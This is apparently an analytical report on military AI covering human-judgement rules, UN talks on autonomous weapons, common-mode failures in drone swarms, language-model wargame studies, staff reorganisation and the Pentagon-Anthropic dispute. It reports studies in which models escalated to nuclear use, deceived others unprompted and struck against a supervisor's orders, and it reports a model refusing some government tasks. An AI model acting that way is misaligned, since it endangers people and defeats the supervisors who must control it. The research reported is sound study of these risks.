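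A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, which describes the future, and the word "critical" leaves room for interpretation. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

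Congress may define human judgement more closely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Under the draft, people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to give its operators monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

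NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the draft bill still doesn't explain what human judgement would look like. The bill mostly specifies what the equipment must allow, so an operator could have a stop button and a data feed but only 20 seconds to decide. Its provisions on records might be the most useful part, because investigators could compare what the software showed with what the reviewer did. The bill assigns much of the weapons testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

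### The Geneva conference

International negotiators have the same disagreement about what to require. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in November 2026 considered whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

Experts from the member states had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works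 by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also led to several meetings being cancelled.

Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed that the experts should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the decision a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution from October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

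The mandate adds no limits for now. It requires the experts to produce a text, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028.

### What one approval can cover

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders must prevent subordinates from breaking these rules and act when they do. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

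None of this determines how many weapons one approval may release. A commander can order an artillery barrage of 100 shells without approving each one, but the shells land within minutes, roughly where the crews aimed them. According to Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

Suppose a colonel releases an armed swarm at noon against military vehicles on a stretch of road through empty farmland, and the approval expires at one. If no civilians are there and the software reliably recognises the vehicles, she can assess the whole attack beforehand. If the approval lasts until evening and refugees start using the road at three, her noon assessment is out of date. She can't call off the attack unless someone notices the refugees and can still reach the swarm. The directive's limits on time and area are meant to keep an attack within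 the conditions the commander assessed. For the same reason, an approval that expires when the link fails would be easier to defend than one that continues.

Location matters as much as time. The protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, and a swarm that hit each vehicle precisely might not break that rule. But "every military vehicle in the town" still covers many attacks, each with different people nearby.

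Approving a swarm's attacks separately can hide their combined effect. If each of 20 strikes has an independent 5 percent chance of killing one civilian, each may look acceptable alone, but together they have a 64 percent chance of killing at least one, and the expected number of deaths is one. Officers who each approve one strike might miss that total, which a colonel approving the whole swarm might see.

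But she can't rely on the total alone. Several states, including Britain, have declared that they judge military advantage for an attack as a whole, which leaves room for argument about how large "an attack" can be. However that is resolved, she can't use a 5 percent average to judge a strike on a truck that has just parked beside a school. Her approval can reasonably cover that strike only if the swarm can detect the change and hold fire or refer the decision to her.

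## How failures spread through a shared system

Every vehicle in the colonel's armed swarm runs the same software, so if that software can't recognise a school, none of them can. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many units fail in the same way at the same time. A shared controller could make fewer mistakes than the lieutenants it replaced and still cause worse accidents, because many vehicles would make the same mistake at once.

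### Ten units and one model

Suppose ten units each misjudge a certain situation 5 percent of the time. The table compares ten units that judge independently with ten that share one model, assuming that whenever one of the units sharing the model is wrong, all ten are.

| | Independent units | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no errors | 60% | 95% |
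| Chance that all ten err | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The average is the same, but the shared model usually looks better. If an army ran 20 exercises, it would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors from the shared model. With independent units, that chance would be less than 1 in 28,000. The army would therefore learn about the shared fault later, perhaps during a war.

Independent units can also correct each other by voting, but copies of one model cannot. The chance that six or more of the ten independent units are wrong at once is about 1 in 360,000.

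Real units fall in between, because vehicles with the same model still see a truck from different angles. Even so, if only one of the five percentage points of error comes from a fault that affects every unit, the chance that all ten err is about 1 percent, roughly 100 billion times the figure for independent units.

If each error killed one person, the expected number of deaths would be the same in both columns, but the army would still have reason to care whether drones fail one at a time or all at once. If one drone fails, the other nine can finish a search. A neighbouring state might accept a single stray shot as an accident but treat ten at once as an attack.

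### Where shared faults come from

An error can spread even when nothing is broken. If a staff officer enters the border a kilometre too far east, every search drone may cross the real border while reporting that it is within its limits. Comparing the drones with one another would not reveal the error, because they all use the same wrong border.

Unfamiliar conditions can cause a backup to fail along with the original. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and on the new rocket's different flight path, a number grew too large for the space the program allowed it. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

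Bad data can spread even between vehicles with different software. If one drone wrongly reports a launcher and nine others relay the report, headquarters may count ten separate sightings. The software has to record where each report began so that headquarters can tell repeated reports from independent ones.

Updates reach many machines by design. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed manual repair.

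An intruder who controls a shared server may be able to reach every vehicle that accepts its messages. An average error rate is a poor measure of this danger, because an intruder can choose the worst moment to attack. In a swarm with a central planner, a lost link can also stop vehicles that are working properly.

### Language models in simulated crises

A shared fault can be a tendency in judgement as well as a software bug. If many headquarters ask the same language model for advice, its tendencies may affect all of them. Researchers have looked for such tendencies by having models play governments in fictional crises.

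An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times with each model.

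All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attacks for 7 percent of its actions in the scenario without an initial conflict. In the same scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama, and none for GPT-4 and Claude.

The scores exaggerate some of the escalation, because it takes two peaceful actions to cancel one act of posturing. All eight nations also ran on the same model, so the experiment can't separate a tendency to escalate from the effect of a model reacting to copies of itself. Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

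*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with human experts. In a wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and the models simulated such teams in separate games. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

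All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. A more worrying result for a commander's staff is that the simulated team members mostly agreed with each other. Describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A general who asked one model to play ten advisers might therefore get much the same opinion from all of them.

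In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a test of 12 models by Xu and colleagues (2025), including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. It reports that models sometimes deceived others without being told to or launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't prevent this.

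*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that the alarm was premature. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

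These are large effects from changes that anyone can make. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their aims. Lower randomness also makes a shared system's answers more alike, so if the usual answer is wrong, more headquarters will get it wrong together.

#### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more capable models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

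In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, though the models sometimes reduced the violence.

A player's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT chose a less extreme action and the game's rules escalated it to simulate an accident or an unauthorised action. The rules escalated 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions in this way, and at least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* misreads the 86 percent as models exceeding their own reasoning.

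GPT used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes this as one of the most policy-relevant results. Testing GPT only without deadlines would have made it look much safer. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

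The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory. A player that conceded would normally lose territory, which may partly explain the lack of concessions. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because there were only 21 games.

#### The same model in a different test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less escalation when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and chose actual use in under 2 percent.

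GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of model can't explain why its results differed. Part of the gap comes from whether nuclear use is counted per turn or per game. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would use them at least once in 28 percent of games if the turns were independent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the opponents, rules and deadlines.

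Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. So if five headquarters asked one model the same question, they would often get different advice, and its errors would be less uniform than in the example of the ten units. A consistent model isn't necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escigation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

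The country mattered more than the added wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In the 2025 benchmark, models recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, so a bias in one test may not carry over to another. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed options left out obvious choices such as asking for more information.

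#### What the games show about command

In these games, language models stood in for governments or their advisers. None of the games tested an orchestrator, a chain of command or a general who could reject the advice. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games produce data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflicts. The cause of the escalation is also unsettled, and League and Dawson (2026) pose it as a question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

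The results do support a limited warning that commanders shouldn't treat one answer from planning software as the model's stable judgement, because a deadline, a different country or another run may change it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame run by a language model should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. He is particularly concerned about games in which a model both chooses actions and decides their consequences. The 2024 eight-nation game came close to this, since one language model chose the actions and another described the results.

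### How two automated forces could escalate

In a hypothetical case, two armies have armed drones on either side of a border, and each side's software responds to an attack with twice as many drones as took part in it. One drone misidentifies a patrol as an attack and fires. The other side responds with two drones, the first side responds with four, and the number keeps doubling. If each response takes five seconds, the tenth comes 50 seconds after the first shot and involves 1,024 drones. An officer who needs two minutes to notice, understand and stop the exchange would stop it more than a minute after that tenth response.

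A common-mode failure would speed up this exchange and make it look more deliberate. If ten drones misread the patrol together, the exchange would pass 1,000 drones after seven answers instead of ten.

Whether a fight between drones grows or dies out depends more on the size of each response relative to the last than on speed. If the first attack involves *a* drones and each response is *r* times as large as the last, the *n*th response involves *a* × *r*ⁿ drones. If *r* is 2, the fight grows until one side runs out of drones. If *r* is one half, ten drones draw five in response, then two or three, and the fight dies out however fast the machines are.

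The argument therefore depends on several assumptions. Both armies must let machines return fire without approval. The software must respond at least as strongly as the attack it detects, and it must fail to recognise an accident. Enough armed vehicles must be within reach, and neither army can have set a limit that would stop the exchange.

Distance often limits how quickly events can unfold. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cross two kilometres, so deciding in a millisecond saves little time. Missiles and cyberattacks leave people much less time. Armies can also choose a small multiplier, and have some reason to, because losing a few drones does far less harm than starting a war. But they may remove their ceilings if they expect to lose their drones on the ground by waiting. Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, expects very short timelines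 to give planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

Recognising an accident is hard even with time to think. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew about it. GPT once treated its own accident as a chance to look unpredictable, which suggests that the side that knows won't necessarily try to de-escalate.

Financial markets offer a partial comparison. On 6 May 2010, automated trading worsened a sudden fall in American share prices. A futures exchange's computers then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that can pause both sides, though they could agree in advance on a hotline or a minimum distance between their drones.

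The loss of control that Scharre fears could begin with an exchange like this. The mechanism is plausible, but no public evidence shows two automated forces escalating this way in a real conflict. Armies can do a lot to reduce the danger because it depends heavily on rules they write themselves.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Restricting where and when drones may act limits the harm from a misjudgement, though it doesn't make one less likely. If ten drones may act for only an hour within one square kilometre, a shared error can't spread further or last longer, provided the limits work. The drawback is that a target truck can escape by driving out of the area. The drones also need reliable position and time data, which jamming may block, and an incorrectly entered boundary affects all of them.

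An army must also decide what each vehicle does when it loses contact. A search drone can often continue safely, at least for a while. An armed drone should normally stop attacking and go somewhere safe, but this lets an enemy send the force home by jamming the link. If 40 drones return together, they may also crowd one landing site, so designers need to give them different heights and waiting areas.

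Staged release works well against updates that fail quickly. After a faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release updates of that kind in stages. If an army updates ten of its 1,000 drones first, an update that disables every drone it reaches will disable only ten. But the other 990 drones have to wait, which is dangerous if the update fixes a security flaw that an enemy is already using. The method also misses rare faults. If a fault appears in 1 percent of missions and each of the ten drones flies once, the army has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

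#### A second model as a check

Using different models for planning and checking helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are bad and the checker catches 90 percent of the bad ones, so five get through. If the checker is a different model but makes the same mistake that produced 20 of the bad plans, it misses those 20 and three of the other 30, so 23 get through.

Systems built by different people can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. On one dataset, when two models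 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

A checker that uses a different method or source of information is probably better than a second language model. The geofence in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone interface is one example. But checks take time and reject some good plans.

An army could instead run five of its ten units on one company's software and five on another's. If the two systems erred independently, the chance that all ten units err would drop from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but the chance that exactly five err would rise from zero to 9.5 percent. The army would also have to train people on both systems and maintain both. A shared orchestrator above the two systems could again expose all ten units to a single fault.

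#### Testing and recall

The crisis games suggest that testers of planning software should repeat each question, change the order of the options, vary the countries and include deadlines. As Matlin argues, a wargame can expose failures, but passing one doesn't establish that a system is safe.

Physical systems need many trials as well. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 missions, an army needs about 300 missions in a row without it. If all 300 take place on the same range in good weather, the army learns little about how the system handles fog or a jammed radio. Realistic tests are slow and expensive, and may show an observer how the force operates.

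Finally, people need a way to recall the vehicles that they have tested while other parts of the system were failing. The recall should use a separate path from the software it is meant to stop, so that one fault can't disable both. The recall order also has to reach every vehicle. If each of 40 drones has an independent 98 percent chance of receiving it, the chance that all 40 do is 45 percent. The recall system is also a target, because an intruder who could use it could send the whole force home.

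An army can guard against missed recall messages by making permission expire. A drone that needs new permission every ten minutes stops when none arrives, so the recall no longer depends on a signal getting through. However, jamming can then end the mission. An army might accept that for armed drones but not for the sergeant's search.

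## What adoption changes inside armed forces

Adopting the software changes jobs as well as equipment. For example, a permission that expires every ten minutes is a good safeguard only if somebody in the army knows why the limit is ten minutes, has tested what happens when the permission expires, and would notice if an update changed the limit. Few traditional staff officers learned to do this. Armed forces have so far announced many more changes than they have carried out.

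In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers secure versions of commercial language models to all three million of its military, civilian and contractor personnel, according to Breaking Defense. Whether such tools should lead to much smaller military staffs is still disputed.

### The case for smaller staffs

Benjamin Jensen, an international relations scholar and US Army reserve officer, argues for smaller staffs in an August 2025 American University essay, *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He thinks Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern headquarters. Armies have kept that structure and added people to deal with air, space and information, so officers spend more time coordinating with each other. A staff of 60 contains 1,770 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a staff of 20 contains 190.

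Large headquarters are also easy to find. A satellite image in Jensen's essay shows that the strongest electronic emissions from an American brigade training in California came from its command posts. He also cites the Russian headquarters lost in Ukraine at what became known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts".

He proposes to fix this with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through several steps toward a goal on their own. The agents would combine intelligence, read doctrine and draft plans. The remaining officers would spend less time on slides and more on asking what could go wrong.

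Jensen led a team at CSIS that compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios of a Chinese attack on Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and a landing. Jensen reports that the "Adaptive Staff Model", which draws on the work of the sociologist Andrew Abbott, beat the alternatives in all three scenarios, with several AI models. Planning is continuous in this design. Agents keep revising a menu of options as new data arrive, people correct them, and the commander chooses an option and refines it.

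The test seems to have compared different ways of organising a staff with agents, so it can't show that 20 officers with agents plan better than 60 without them. The essay also gives no scores and doesn't say who judged the plans. In Jensen's experiments at Marine Corps University, basic language models sped up staff work and suggested new options, which is better evidence about speed than about quality. The options that models suggest might also vary from run to run, as models' answers did in his later nuclear benchmark.

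Small staffs are also fragile. A headquarters of 20 that works around the clock in three shifts has about seven people on duty at a time. If a missile kills five people, a headquarters of 20 loses a quarter of its staff, while a headquarters of 60 loses 8 percent. Jensen's argument about survival therefore holds only if small headquarters are much harder to hit.

Jensen himself warns that many users who lack training in AI and analysis treat a model as a substitute for critical thinking. He adds that general-purpose models contain more information about pop culture than about war. He wants more computing power and better cybersecurity, but considers changes to officers' education the most important reform.

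Cutting staff would make this risk worse. If 60 officers spend an eight-hour day on three plans, each plan gets 160 hours of human attention. If 20 officers receive 30 plans from their agents, each plan gets a little over five hours. Even a diligent officer might then accept assumptions she would have questioned if she had written them herself.

### How future commanders would learn judgement

Junior planners do much of the routine work that Jensen wants to automate, and they learn from it. Suppose a captain works out a fuel plan by hand, and during an exercise her trucks queue for three hours at a narrow bridge. Fifteen years later, as a colonel, she sees a tight timetable in a plan from the software and asks about the bridges. An officer who had only approved the software's fuel plans might not think to ask.

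Fewer junior posts also leave an army with fewer officers to choose from when it fills senior posts. If a headquarters has 30 junior posts and each officer stays two years, 150 officers pass through in a decade. With six posts, only 30 do. If one in ten is an outstanding planner, the army can pick its future chiefs of staff from 15 such people with 30 posts, but from only three with six.

Nobody can measure this loss yet, because the officers who check the software today learned to plan without it. An army could cut its junior posts and see no harm until those officers retired.

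The best reply is that agents could give young officers more practice than they get now. A captain might plan against a simulated enemy 50 times a year, compared with two or three large exercises. Jensen wants military schools to use the classroom as a laboratory for this kind of work. But a captain can learn only what the simulation includes. If simulated trucks never queue at bridges, every captain who trains on it will repeatedly learn that bridges don't matter, and the army's officers could then all make the same mistake (a common-mode failure).

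Armies could keep some planning posts for training, even where software is faster, and have officers write their own plan before they see the software's. This would give officers practice and show how often they merely agree with the machine. Writing a separate plan would use up some of the time the software saves, so it will be tempting to skip.

### New specialists

The US Army has so far changed its careers by adding specialists. In 2024, its special operations command was preparing a career for robotics technicians. Major General Jason Slider said that year that the army needed somebody to plan operations with robots, fit the robots into wider operations and manage machines that units expect to lose, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS*.

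The US Army's first ten warrant officers in the 390A robotics specialty have qualified after a 19-week course in which they build drones from scratch (UA.News, *US Army introduces 390A robotics specialty*). Warrant officers rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers and specialise in technical work. The ten will join brigades and similar formations, where they will program and repair robots and advise commanders. The Army made this a separate career so that special operations soldiers wouldn't have to master yet another complex skill.

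The Army has also created a career field in AI and machine learning for commissioned officers. It opened the field to transfers in January 2026 and promised graduate-level training, as Sampson reported in *Army stands up AI, machine-learning career field for officers* (2025). Further posts are only planned. On 1 October 2026 the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to add drone and robotics specialists to all units that could use them. The day before, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that every service would phase in new career paths for "autonomous warfighters", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*.

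People in these jobs have no authority to decide what a brigade does. But if a colonel can't judge whether a swarm will work in fog, the technician advising the colonel may effectively make the decision.

### The American reorganisation

DAWG, which co-sponsors the orchestrator challenge, grew out of Replicator, a Biden administration effort to produce large numbers of drones. DAWG started with a budget of $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, more than for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Congress had not approved the money by mid-October.

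The office for unmanned systems that took over DAWG in June covers small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, defences against drones, and swarming software, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). It decides whether programmes advance through development. It can also stop any system from reaching the field and make the services move money between programmes. Other parts of the Pentagon must clear their drone plans with it before they talk to Congress. The largest programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, stay with the services.

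In October a Pentagon official announced that DAWG would move again. A new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, within US Special Operations Command, would absorb it and support Project Agincourt (UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

The project is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger, heavily armoured French force. The project is supposed to lead to the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth's memo describes a headquarters organised around a mission instead of a region, like US Cyber Command, but with its own people, budget and authority to buy equipment. US Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1987, has similar powers.

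This command is still a plan. The president could establish a basic version under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command", with its own career fields but less purchasing authority. US Southern Command also announced its own "Autonomous Warfare Command" in April, as Seapower Magazine (2026) reported.

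The Army has chosen an existing command to become its Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, under a three-star general. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that one corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats, another will test an armoured reconnaissance company, and a third will test a company that clears obstacles. The plans give little indication of how many soldiers such units need or what rank their leaders should hold, but the trials could show both once the Army has run them and published the results.

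### One central office and many buyers

Hegseth's promise to move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units is hard to reconcile with one Washington office's power to stop those units from getting a drone. Two of his officials, West and Strasiser, who lead Agincourt, tried to do so in a letter of 19 October. They promised that commanders in the Pacific and Europe could each build their own mix of systems and, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, wrote that they would "not replace one bureaucracy with another".

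This would move some choices from Washington to the commander responsible for the whole Pacific, not to frontline units. A captain would make those choices only if that commander delegated them.

If a new enemy jammer makes its drones useless, a brigade that has its own money and can pick another radio might fly them again within weeks. If regional headquarters has to choose the replacement and Washington has to approve it, the brigade might wait months. But if 20 brigades buy separately, they may end up with 20 kinds of drone that no common orchestrator can direct. Central standards solve that problem but make buying somewhat slower.

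These changes concern who buys equipment. Under Hegseth's memo, the new command would integrate forces from the services "in support of" the regional commanders, which suggests that those commanders would direct the swarms in a war. The reorganisation would therefore centralise money and technical standards much more clearly than the right to decide what a swarm does. The memo called for a plan by 30 October to set out the command relationships, which will matter more for control than the new commander's rank.

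Ukraine, which Hegseth cites as a model of adaptation, combines central and local choice differently. It has a central organisation too, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which it made a separate branch in 2024. But its government also gives units points for strikes they can confirm on video, which they can spend on drones in an online market called Brave1. A battalion whose drones have stopped working can order another type without first persuading the general staff.

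The Ukrainian scheme has drawbacks. Successful units get more equipment, which helps them earn more points, while units with less visible tasks may fall behind. The scheme also centralises influence in an unusual way, because the government sets the point value of each target and can redirect many crews by changing those values, without giving an order.

An American version might work less well. Ukrainian units can often talk to a drone workshop within a day's drive, but American units in the western Pacific would be an ocean away from most of their suppliers.

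### Civilian technologists in headquarters

The sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, he found that armed forces mostly use AI for planning, targeting and cyber operations, and that it supports people's decisions instead of replacing them. He also rejects the term "human-machine teaming" because it implies that machines are people's equals.

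King's other main finding is that AI brings civilian technologists into military headquarters, which fits Probasco's account of how Maven developed. Engineers need to be close by to fix the software quickly. While there, they learn what commanders want, and commanders come to rely on them to explain what the software can do.

King's 123 interviews are good evidence of how people work together, but weaker evidence of how much the engineers change decisions, since insiders may exaggerate or play down their own importance. He also did his research before the American plans of autumn 2026 for whole autonomous companies, so his finding about decision support may describe an early stage.

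Jacobin goes further than King, arguing that corporate software preserves just enough "human control" on paper to deflect responsibility. This claim about motives and accountability could be true, but it doesn't follow from the presence of engineers in a headquarters.

### Defaults, updates and terms of use

A supplier can influence how a force operates through software settings, even when none of its staff are present. Suppose the sergeant's drones can fly for 60 minutes, and the supplier's engineer has set them to turn back when 30 percent of the battery remains. Each drone flies for 42 minutes before it turns back. With a reserve of 20 percent, it would fly for 48. Across 40 drones, the larger reserve reduces the search by four hours of flying time per launch. The sergeant may have the right to change the setting, but she may not know that it exists.

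The thresholds in an image classifier work the same way, because they determine which trucks an analyst sees. An update can change either setting overnight in every unit without an order. The engineers rarely mean to take part in a military decision, but they have to choose some number, and most users keep it.

Some suppliers also try to exert influence openly through their terms of use. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. After talks failed, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws.

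Courts have since split over the designation. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck it down under one of the two laws behind it and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked a wider order against doing business with the company. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work (Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

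Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington court wrote that Anthropic could enforce contractual restrictions "through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The court also noted that Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved those cases.

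In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that developers will be reluctant to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

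The Pentagon reasonably worries that a model could refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". But replacing Anthropic doesn't achieve this, because any other supplier also trains its model, and that training affects what the model refuses, which risks it mentions and how it interprets a vague order. A contract that permits all lawful uses doesn't determine how the model will respond to the Pentagon's requests. If a restriction is written into the contract, the customer at least knows where one of the limits is.

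The Pentagon also invites suppliers to influence what it will want next. Hegseth's Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, will identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by 28 January 2027. Its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril and the politician Newt Gingrich, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. USBE and Information Technology's *Army establishes 49B AI/ML career path* mentions that the Army has also commissioned technology executives from Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels to serve as senior advisers. These people have knowledge that the Pentagon needs, but Musk's companies and Anduril sell to the Pentagon, so Musk and Luckey could profit from the gaps that the study finds.

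### Ways to limit dependence

Armed forces can limit suppliers' influence through contracts, open interfaces and their own expertise.

A contract can require the supplier to list the default settings, announce changes and let the army refuse an update or return to the previous version. An army that refuses updates, however, keeps the old version's faults. The army can also run the software on its own network. During the court case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, which suggests that control over installation can remove one kind of influence. The court still took into account Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

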